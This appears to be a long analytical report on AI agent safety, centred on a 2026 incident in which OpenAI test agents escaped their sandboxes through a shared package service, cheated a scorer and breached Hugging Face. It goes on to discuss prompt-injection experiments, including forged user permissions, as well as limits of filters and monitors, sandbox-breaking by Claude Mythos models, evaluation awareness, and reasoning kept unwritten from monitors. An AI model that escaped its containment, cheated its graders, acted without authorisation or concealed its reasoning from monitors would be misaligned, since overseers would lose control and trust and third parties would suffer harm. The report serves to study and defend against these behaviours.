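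METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the rebuilt board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The attacking agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. On 16 July, before anyone had identified the attacker, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models.

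### Which controls were on

To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI tested them without many of the safeguards in its products. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, calls this kind of testing "totally normal" in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*.

| Control | During the test |
|---|---|
| Instructions to use only the specified flaw | On |
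| Sandbox with no direct internet access | On |
| Limited access to the package service | On, but the service had flaws that nobody had discovered |
| Security alerts for unusual network and account activity | On |
| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking | Off |
| System prompt and harness from OpenAI's products | Not used |
| Second model that reviews risky actions | Not used |
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | Not used on this test |

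The last of these, chain-of-thought monitoring, uses a model to read the text that an agent writes while working out what to do. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way.

### What OpenAI found about the models

During training, the research model had received high scores for cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and got full credit. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend. OpenAI reviewed the training records and found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their environment as one training run went on. The company says this "may have contributed" to the incident, and a trend in one run can't support a much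 stronger claim.

The second finding is that the agents rarely gave up when they were stuck, whereas an honest agent would have reported the problem. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Part of the reason may be that an agent with a solvable task finishes it and stops, while one with an impossible task has time to look around. Many of the tasks really were impossible. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. The agents joined the board more often when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

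METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, a slightly different motive from the search for answers that OpenAI describes. Within hours of starting the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper about the benchmark and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

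Agents also adopted one another's goals. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another then wrote "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. The second agent had no authority to give permission, so its message worked much like a prompt injection, although no outsider had planted it. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. They often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they expected it to help the group.

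Some agents declined to take part. One called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Others objected to particular tactics or tried to stop the transfer of private data. About 500 agents used the board but did not attack Hugging Face. Not all of them necessarily refused, since some had probably stopped running before the attack began.

Nearly all these agents had the same weights, so the refusals show that the model had some restraint but did not apply it reliably. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, so even good reliability might not have been enough. If 99% of 20,000 agents had stayed within bounds, 200 would not have, and each could have passed on what it found to the rest.

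### What OpenAI found about the surroundings

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Using the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products could cut that rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI's technical report calls the experiments preliminary and names the Codex harness in one place and the ChatGPT harness in another, so the figure is best taken as a rough sign of a large effect. If that reduction had applied evenly across the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. So few agents might never have organised an attack, but one of them could still have found the way out.

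OpenAI also concluded that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the company ran this comparison after the incident, having used what it learned to make its monitors better at spotting such behaviour in past records. An alert also has to lead someone to stop the test. The responders to the 27 June alert, two weeks before the breach, understood much of what was happening but let the test continue.

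OpenAI has since changed its response to the most severe alerts. Responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This change could matter as much as the monitor itself, because the activity no longer continues by default when responders are unsure.

### Why neither finding is cleanly "model" or "system"

OpenAI changed the harness and the system prompt together and left the model's weights alone, so the 100-fold reduction does not show how much system-level controls contributed. At least some of the reduction must have come from the model following different instructions, because a system prompt acts through the model. The harness may also have limited what the agents could do, which would be a system-level effect.

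A chain-of-thought monitor runs outside the agent and can trigger a shutdown, but it depends on the agent writing down what it is doing, so an attack planned without a written trace would have been much harder to catch this way. The agents in this incident were remarkably open in their reasoning, even about deceiving the automated scorer. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on a model's reasoning, so the model has little incentive to make it look good. If so, a decision about training made an outside control useful.

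The causes of the incident also lay in both the model and the system. The research model was in training while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. Agents that used these shortcuts could score better, and OpenAI thinks that training reinforced improvising ways to communicate. A weakness in the system had therefore shaped the model. Erasing the board did not undo what the model had learned, and the model looked for similar weaknesses in the rebuilt system.

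### One service shared by many sandboxes

Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, points out that the agents turned the package service, the only network access OpenAI allowed them, into a message board. Each agent had its own sandbox, but the shared service connected the sandboxes, acting as one of Lampson's storage channels.

Such a connection changes how a developer should estimate what an agent can do. Hundreds of agents that share discoveries can combine what each of them finds, and some will take risks for the others. METR found that some agents ran experiments to help the group, even though the experiments were likely to ruin their own attempts at the test. An engineer who looks at only one sandbox might therefore underestimate what the agents could do with the package service.

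According to METR, the agents needed only the permissions for installing packages to leave each other messages on the main board, so fixing the flaws in the package service would not have closed this channel. They did need to exploit a flaw to get online.

OpenAI similarly concludes that cutting the agents' direct internet connection was not enough while they could reach other services that had one. The company now bars its riskiest workloads from indirect internet access as well, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the services they share. Giving each agent a separate, read-only copy of the packages it needs would also close this message board, but it would use more storage and be less convenient.

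### A failed container or a bad objective

The first diagnosis is that OpenAI isolated the test poorly and can do better. Saxe says the company should probably have used an air gap, meaning no connection between the test and the outside world. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, says in the same article that the test appeared to be neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit systems in nuclear plants. She says an environment connected to a package service was never truly sealed off.

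The second diagnosis is that the models were pursuing the wrong objective, which containment cannot correct. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to patch the escape routes its models find but cannot patch everything "a creative AI can do". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network supports stronger containment but wants people to prepare for a time when even the best practices aren't enough. NYU Tandon professor Justin Cappos says in the school's *What Went Wrong* that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless their developers train them not to.

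OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company initially saw the incident mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

Few of these people are entirely on one side. Common Dreams quotes Khlaaf blaming "faulty reward functions", which are part of training, as well as the limits of sandboxing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, worries about what more powerful models will do, but also tells Scientific American that a company building AI has "to be able to contain it".

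Some of the disagreement is about the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejects it because the agents were doing a task they had been given, though they cheated. Hobbhahn accepts it in the sense that their behaviour was clearly unintended, but does not claim that they had malicious goals of their own. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites Samuel Hammond's narrower definition, under which a rogue AI has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The agents did not clearly meet that definition. They tried to deceive the automated scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers.

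A complete air gap would have protected Hugging Face. It also avoids the employee's objection, because it removes the connection instead of patching one route at a time. But the agents would still have tried to fool the scorer, leaving OpenAI with a worthless test result and a model that had learned to cheat. Better training might have prevented both problems, but nobody could have guaranteed that in advance, especially for a test designed to bring out a model's full hacking ability.

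An air gap is also only an option for tests, because in real use the invoice assistant has to reach the user's mail and bank. If its payment tool stopped working and it found a password for another account in an old email, a persistent assistant might log in and pay the florist from that account. A sandbox that lets it reach the bank would not prevent this, but a capability limited to the one payment would, as long as the bank rejected every other way of paying. An assistant trained to report that it was stuck would not try to log in.

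Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's governance, emphasizes the people involved. Employees decided how to test an unfamiliar model, whether to supervise it and how soon to restart after finding agents working together. The decision of 27 June supports this reading. Stopping the test that day would have helped, as would a better container and a better-trained model.

OpenAI's response addresses both diagnoses. It locked away the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It is adding stronger isolation and now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. It is also expanding training rewards for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and training models to distrust instructions from agents without authority. Green reports that in late September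 OpenAI again paused training of its latest internal model after catching an agent using a remote chatbot.

### What one case can establish

OpenAI had tested this sandbox and considered it secure, but its agents got out without any person directing them to. This one case is enough to show that developers can't assume agents in separate sandboxes will act separately, or that an agent will stay within a hacking test because it was instructed to.

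We can't reliably estimate from this incident how often similar ones will happen, because it involved impossible tasks, a model trained for persistence, unusually large reasoning budgets, missing safeguards and a shared service, a combination OpenAI calls rare. Because these factors occurred together, we also can't tell from it which one was decisive. Researchers could vary one factor at a time in new experiments, as OpenAI began to do with the harness and prompt, but METR had no access to the research model because OpenAI had restricted it.

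Most of the evidence also comes from OpenAI, the company responsible. METR's three investigators worked there for six days, and their agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI responded. The 100-fold reduction and the claim about an earlier alarm are therefore supported only by OpenAI's statements. METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found errors in the agents' work and could not rule out deception, though it noticed none.

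No one can tell how typical this case is from the incidents that companies choose to publish. Booth notes that the new state laws in California and New York require a report only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose this incident.

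## Harm that outside controls cannot recognise

A payment limit works without any understanding of what an agent is doing. That makes it hard to fool, but it also treats good and bad payments of the same size alike. The argument against relying on system-level controls starts from this weakness. An outside control enforces rules that somebody has written, and any rules loose enough to let the agent work also permit much of the harm it can do. The problem is worse for more general agents, because people can specify less of their work in advance.

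### What a specification takes for granted

Even a very precise specification starts from the user's request. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a policy system built mostly at Google. Like Progent, it uses a language model to write a policy for each request and ordinary code to enforce that policy. Its rules can also depend on what the agent has already done and read. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent may pay only after reading the list of invoices, and it may pay only the right amount to Acme.

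Sapien does not judge the request. If a user asks for a scam email, the policy permits it, so any refusal has to come from the model's safety training or a separate content filter. If a user names the wrong file to delete, the policy permits that deletion too. An employee who asks the invoice assistant to pay a friend for work nobody did would get a policy that permits the payment. The employer could add a rule, such as requiring a matching purchase order, but an employee who can raise purchase orders could satisfy it.

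### Harm within the permissions

An assistant can cause harm without making a tool call. For example, a user might ask whether it is safe to pay a new florist a large deposit by bank transfer, and the assistant might wrongly say yes. The user then makes the payment themselves, so the monitor has no tool call to check. An assistant could also manipulate a lonely user into paying for a subscription month after month, through messages that are each friendly and true. A rule could limit the number of messages, but it couldn't detect the pressure in them.

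An agent doing faulty work makes the tool calls that the task needs. Tiffany and colleagues wrote attack goals for Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and software tasks. One task asks the agent to plan a walking route across a campus and save it to a file, and the attacker wants the route to lead through dangerous construction zones. In another, the agent compiles interview feedback, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a strong hire. In both cases, the agent writes the expected kind of file in the expected place.

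To see how many attacks a policy leaves open, the researchers assumed that an attacker controlled the agent completely. They asked whether the policy allowed any series of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

| Policy | Attacks ruled out on AgentDojo | Attacks ruled out on Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools for each task | 83–87% | 22–35% |
| Sapien | 93–95% | 62–85% |

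The ranges cover four models. Results on Toolathlon are worse because its attack goals use tools that the user's task also needs. Of the attacks that Sapien left open, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on what some text meant, which a fixed rule can't judge.

These shares depend on which goals the researchers chose, so they aren't estimates of how much real harm falls within an agent's permissions. One goal, which was only to make the agent output a certain sentence, accounted for 36% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo. Sapien can also use a language model for narrow checks, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The researchers assumed that an attacker would fool every such check, but in practice the checks would probably stop some of these attacks.

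A screening model outside the agent can read for meaning, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can't always recognise a harmful prompt. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker puts a harmful instruction inside a puzzle, then hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A powerful model has time to solve the puzzle, but a much faster filter can't detect that the prompt contains one.

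A related proof applies to filters that check a model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of client. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe.

That conclusion is too broad for agents. The proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, but the models in them are, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge, possibly contrived. They show that no filter can work for every possible model, but a filter may still work well on the models people use. The proofs are also about recognising harmful text. A £500 payment limit doesn't depend on recognising anything, so it still holds when a hidden instruction gets past the filter. Nor does a filter's failure make the model's own judgement reliable.

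### Contextual integrity

A fixed rule can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved address. But *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* notes that it can't stop the agent from telling an approved contact too much. What counts as too much depends on the relationship. A florist needs a delivery address and a doctor needs test results, but sending either one the other's information would be a breach, even if both are approved contacts.

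Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, first published in 2004, describes such expectations. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which it takes place. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, extend the theory from sharing information to taking actions. Each norm has five parameters, shown here for case B, where planted text asks the assistant to forward the mailbox:

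| Parameter | What it means for an agent | In case B |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request | The outsider who planted the text |
| Receiver | Who gets the result | The owner of an unknown address |
| Subject | Whose data or interests the action affects | The user and everyone who has written to the user |
| Information type | What data or action the request is for | A whole mailbox |
| Transmission principle | What authorises the action | Nothing, since the user asked only for a payment |

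Changing one parameter can change whether an action is harmful. If the user had asked the assistant to send the same mailbox to a lawyer, the same tool call could be entirely proper.

On this account, a prompt injection gives the agent a false value for one of the parameters. Text disguised as a system message gives a false sender, and a false claim that the user has already agreed gives a false transmission principle. The attack doesn't need to contain an instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If the approval is real, an assistant that ignores everything in the email would be wrong to refuse the refund.

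### The paired-email experiment

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of realistic business emails that differ in one clause. In one pair, a colleague sends a revised supplier agreement. One version claims that company rules have already authorised the recipient's email assistant to acknowledge it, while the other only mentions that an automated reply would be fine.

They first gave the emails to two of Meta's classifiers for detecting prompt injections, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen email with a false claim a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen neutral one. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59, and guessing gives 0.5.

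Scores near chance are unsurprising here. The researchers had left out phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which such classifiers learn to detect, and the classifiers never saw the user's request. A claim of authority is suspicious only if the user didn't grant that authority, so even a much better classifier would struggle if it saw only the email.

The second test used complete agents with a tool for sending mail. In half of the runs, the user asked only for a summary, so the agent should have sent nothing. In the other half, the user asked it to reply. The researchers compared Llama 3.3 with Meta's SecAlign version, which had been trained further to follow the user's request over planted instructions.

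| Model | Sent mail when asked only to read, neutral email | Sent mail when asked only to read, false claim | Sent mail when asked to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97–98% |
| SecAlign | 85.1% | 88.2% | Nearly 100% |

SecAlign's training seems to have made the agent much worse at respecting a read-only request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training taught the model to resist text that looks like an attack, or that it was based on simpler situations than this one. In a separate test with 4,300 human-written injections, neither model sent any mail, but Llama 3.3 reported 89.8% of the attacks to the user and SecAlign reported 54.6%.

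The false claim itself added only three or four percentage points for each model. Both models' main failure was not detecting that the user hadn't asked for a reply. The system prompt may have contributed, because it instructed the agent to send mail directly whenever appropriate, without asking the user first.

Newer models did far better until the attacker adapted the emails. In a sample of 150 scenarios, the original emails got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send mail in only 0.67% of cases. The rate rose to 96.7% when another model rewrote each email in response to feedback, in three series of up to 15 attempts. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it further down the email, so that the agent treated the forged permission as the user's own words. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on two OpenAI models and one from Google, in 63–93% of cases.

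A simple outside rule would have prevented these model failures. If the user asks only for a summary, the harness can withhold the tool for sending mail, so a forged permission has no effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence against letting the model decide what it is permitted to do than against system-level control. Outside rules work less well when the user allows replies, because someone still has to decide which replies are appropriate.

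Another test, closer to this problem, used 100 email threads in which a colleague asked for an internal task that the user had authorised and a message to an outside contact that the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two, but someone had to think of that limit beforehand.

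### Two situations that look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. Their appendix proves a version of the claim. Consider two situations in which the agent has exactly the same information. In one, an action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has arranged for everything to look the same, and the action is harmful. Whatever the policy, it must give the action the same probability, $p$, in both. The chance of carrying out the attack is then $p$, the chance of blocking the legitimate action is $1-p$, and

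$$p + (1 - p) = 1$$

At least one of the two errors must have a probability of one half or more. Cases A and C are such a pair when the user has never paid the florist before, because the invoices look alike and only the owner of the account differs.

The proof applies equally whether the policy is a payment rule in the harness, a trained model or an accounts clerk, so it gives no reason to prefer the model's judgement to an outside control. They differ in the information they have. A rule that checks only the details of a tool call will confuse more situations than a model that has read the email and last month's invoice. But an attacker may have written part of what the model reads, while the harness can consult records that the attacker can't change.

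The paper's title is also stronger than its theorem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that the proof doesn't show that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment. If a trusted source can reveal which situation the agent is in, the two no longer look the same and the theorem doesn't apply to them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents gain autonomy. This is plausible, but it is a forecast.

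The theorem also doesn't account for one error being worse than the other, although for a user it usually is. No policy can avoid both errors, but a policy can be designed to risk the one that costs less. Suppose one in 500 convincing first invoices comes from a thief, and checking an invoice takes £1 worth of the user's time. Paying a £180 invoice unchecked loses 36p on average, so checking isn't worth it. For an £18,000 invoice the average loss is £36, so checking is worth it every time.

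### Rules that are too strict and too loose at once

The same rule can block legitimate actions and allow harmful ones. In the examples from Xiang and colleagues, CaMeL's payment rule requires the recipient, but not the amount, to come from the user. It therefore blocks payment of a genuine bill but lets a planted price inflate a repayment.

Changing the rule to fix one failure would worsen the other. If the rule also required the amount to come from the user, the planted price would do no harm, but the assistant could no longer look up a price, as the user wanted. If the rule allowed the recipient to come from an email, the assistant could pay the genuine bill, but it could also pay the thief's.

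Writing a new policy for each task avoids some of this. Sapien takes that approach from *Contextual Agent Security* (2025).

But even the right policy for a task may depend on facts nobody knows at the start, as with the agent fixing a faulty program. In another example from Xiang and colleagues, the user asks the agent to invite a new colleague to a company's chat system, and her username and channels are in a message the agent hasn't yet opened. A policy written before the agent reads that message must either let the agent invite anyone or block the invitation the user wants.

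It is debatable how far generality makes rules unworkable. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) keeps static policies but sorts them by the intentions that developers expect users to have. It claims that this is about as flexible as generating policies during use. Because developers have to predict the intentions, the approach could work well for an invoice assistant, whose users want a handful of things, but it is less convincing for an agent that accepts any request.

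Contextual integrity doesn't remove this difficulty either, because someone has to identify a norm before a monitor can enforce it. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* proposes turning contextual integrity's norms into rules that a monitor checks at every step, using the sender, the recipient, the task and the labels on the data. But *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may turn one instruction into actions across several services, where different expectations apply, and that the relevant norms may be hard to identify in advance.

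### What the replies cost

Developers can write strict rules only for actions that nobody can undo, such as payments and deletions, and leave the rest to the model. This keeps the specification short, but it does nothing about bad advice or faulty work. It's also hard to know which actions need such rules. Nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it, and the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking found out only afterwards that it couldn't restore the booking. Tiffany and colleagues add that whether an action needs confirmation depends partly on how much risk the user accepts, which the request alone doesn't reveal.

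Another reply is to update the policy during the task. If a user asks Sapien to do everything on an online to-do list, the first policy allows the agent only to fetch the list. Once the agent has the list, Sapien writes rules for the tasks on it. This restricts the agent much more than allowing every tool from the start. But anyone who can edit the list can add a task, and the new policy will permit it.

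Writing policies also takes time. Tasks on AgentDojo took 66 to 144 seconds on average with Sapien, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without a policy. On the longer tasks in Toolathlon, the average rose from 548 to 679 seconds. Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an unrestricted agent. In some of these failures, the policy contained a wrong guess about the data, such as "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury". Only 31% of the actions Sapien blocked on AgentDojo led to a permitted action.

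The harness can also prompt the user for clarification. Xiang and colleagues argue that some questions can only be settled this way. If someone requests a summary of "urgent" emails, even a perfect model can't determine whether that means emails with a deadline today or emails with a certain label. However, these prompts interrupt the user, and people who get many requests tend to approve them without reading. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking questions at the start of a task and learning the user's preferences over time, as a new human assistant would.

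Some evidence suggests that experience with legitimate requests helps models stay within their permissions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave three models permission to handle one kind of request, then sent a request that the permission didn't cover. Without any history, the models carried it out in 30–36% of cases. After they had seen up to ten legitimate requests, the rates fell to between 7% and 25%. However, an attacker who influences those early exchanges could teach a model the wrong limits.

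### Whether the account number is true

Asking the user helps less in case C, because the user may have only the thief's email to go by. The user authorised the payment, the amount is right, and the assistant is allowed to pay florists. The missing fact is who owns the account, which no statement of what the assistant may do can supply.

Criminals were using this fraud long before agents existed. *Business Email Compromise* (2024), a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes a wider group of scams in which criminals often take over a real email account and use it to redirect payments. IC3 puts losses from such scams at $3 billion in 2025. It advises confirming any change of account details through a second channel that doesn't depend on the email. In the florist's case, that could mean spending a few minutes phoning the shop, using a number from somewhere other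 than the invoice.

In the euro area, banks can do part of this check. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains how it works. Before a transfer, the payer's bank asks the recipient's bank whether the name and the account number belong together. The answer is a match, a close match, no match, or that verification isn't possible. A harness could use the answer in a rule for payments in euros:

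```
allow make_payment(name, account, amount) when
    name came from the user
    and bank_check(name, account) = "match"
    and amount <= 500
otherwise ask the user
```

The condition on the name is essential. If the assistant took the name from the email, a thief could write that the florist now bills through another company and give that company's real name and account, and the bank would report a match. Even with the condition, a thief who had opened an account under the florist's name might pass the check. The rule is still a permission rule, but it now depends on a fact that the recipient's bank supplies.

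The check also produces false alarms. In *Verification of Payee*, an article for the Euro Banking Association, Kirchmann explains that banks have no common standard for comparing names. A florist who trades as "Rosie's Flowers" but banks under her own name could fail the check. Kirchmann warns that frequent mismatches can lead customers to ignore later warnings. Banco de España says that if the payer goes ahead anyway, the money goes to the account number given, and the bank isn't responsible if that number was wrong.

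Checks like this depend on someone keeping a reliable record. Banks record who holds each account, and a company may have a record of what a department head approved. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that each way of verifying claims covers only some of the claims an attacker could make. For much of the harm an agent can do within its permissions, such as giving poor advice about a deposit or writing a misleading summary of an interview, there may be no record to check against, and someone has to judge the work itself.

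## What changes as agents become more able and more general

The only clear safety gain from more able agents is that they make fewer errors and avoid some of the bad advice and misleading summaries that no fixed rule can detect. But they also find more unexpected routes to a goal, including ways around existing rules, and their owners will probably give them more access.

### Fewer errors, more routes, more access

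Anthropic writes in its article on containment that less able models tend to misread situations and make obvious mistakes, while more able ones make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The company has seen Claude leave a sandbox to finish a task and, in another case, work out which benchmark it was taking and decrypt the answer key. Other companies' models do similar things. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models cheated on hacking tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and that most would not admit it when asked.

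The invoice assistant's payment rule allows at most £500 per payment and £1,000 a day. A weak assistant might misread £180 as £1,800, and the rule would block the payment. A stronger one would read the amount correctly, but given a genuine £900 bill, it might notice that two payments of £450 would both go through. The person who wrote the rule presumably wanted someone to look at any bill above £500, but the rule doesn't check whether separate payments are for the same bill.

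Agents' access has grown quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. That level of access is now routine there because it makes the developers more productive. General agents also need more access than narrow ones. A program that only sorts invoices needs one folder, but an assistant for any office task needs mail, files and payments. Extra access can even make an agent safer in some respects. An assistant that can make phone calls could ring the florist to check a new account number, although a hijacked one could ring the user's colleagues and deceive them.

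### When a lower miss rate is not enough

Suppose $m$ is the miss rate and $R$ is the agent's reach in dollars. If every miss costs the full reach, the expected loss per attempt is

$$L = m \times R$$

With some invented numbers:

| Agent | Miss rate | Reach | Expected loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1% | $1,000 | $10 |
| Newer, with the same access | 0.1% | $1,000 | $1 |
| Newer, with more access | 0.1% | $100,000 | $100 |

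The newer agent fails a tenth as often, but if its reach is a hundred times greater, the expected loss is ten times higher. Its miss rate would have to fall to 0.01% to bring the expected loss back to $10. Most failures would cost less than the full reach, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

The average also doesn't show how often losses happen or how large each one is. Over 1,000 harmful attempts, the older agent would lose $1,000 about ten times, while the newer one would lose $100,000 about once. A small company might survive ten losses of $1,000 but not one of $100,000. It would also get less warning with the newer agent, which has a 61% chance of getting through the first 500 attempts without a failure. An owner who sees that record may well give the agent even more access.

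Engineers can estimate an agent's reach only from the routes they know about, so unexpected routes make the estimate less reliable. The agents that got out of OpenAI's sandbox in July 2026 had a much greater reach than anyone had calculated.

In September 2026, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

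### Claude Mythos 5.2 in the weakened sandbox

The clearest evidence that models are behaving better comes from a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted how often a model used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%.

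Mythos 5 had also misbehaved in testing outside Anthropic. In July 2026, AISI gave it a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Although AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted, actions like these are why a genuine fall from 39% to 3.1% would matter.

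It is hard to know how much of the fall is genuine, because Mythos 5.2 often suspects it is being tested. In one AISI test, a pre-release version considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A short calculation shows why this weakens the 3.1% figure. Let $s$ be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, $r_s$ its misbehaviour rate in those runs, and $r_n$ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

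$$r = s\,r_s + (1-s)\,r_n$$

If $r$ is 3.1%, $s$ is 96%, and the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, then $r_n$ is 0.031 / 0.04, or about 78%. If the model suspected a test only half the time, $r_n$ could be at most 6.2%. When the model suspects a test in almost every run, the results show very little about how it behaves when it doesn't. The 3.1% and 96% come from different tests, so the 78% only illustrates how high $r_n$ could be when $r$ is low and is not an estimate.

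The real situation is probably much better than that worst case. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. If it is just as suspicious during real work, it may behave as well there as it does in tests.

Anthropic has tried to measure when a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices. Its investigators use tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge scores how strongly signs of test awareness connect to something the model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts reached the threshold for such a connection, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The essay criticizes Anthropic for publishing little or nothing about how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

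It isn't obvious whether a model behaves better or worse when it thinks its situation is simulated, because a model that thinks nothing is real may do things it would otherwise avoid. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's July exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so its belief in a simulation can't fully explain those attacks.

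XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behave better than Mythos 5. The possible explanations are better training and awareness of being tested. The 3.1% figure can't distinguish between them, since either would lower it. Opus 5.5 did nearly as well in the weakened sandbox and showed somewhat less test awareness in its audits, which is mild evidence that training explains part of the improvement. A more direct experiment would suppress the internal signs of test awareness and rerun the same scenarios.

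Until someone publishes such results, bad behaviour in a test deserves more weight than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model with bad aims would also have reason to behave well if it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its assessment that test awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that models' tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

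### What a monitor can still see

More able models can also do more reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for a monitor to read. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, reports that AISI measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier had solved only problems that would take the student up to about six minutes. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning would miss any planning the agent does this way.

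AISI also instructed models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, but had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The test did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

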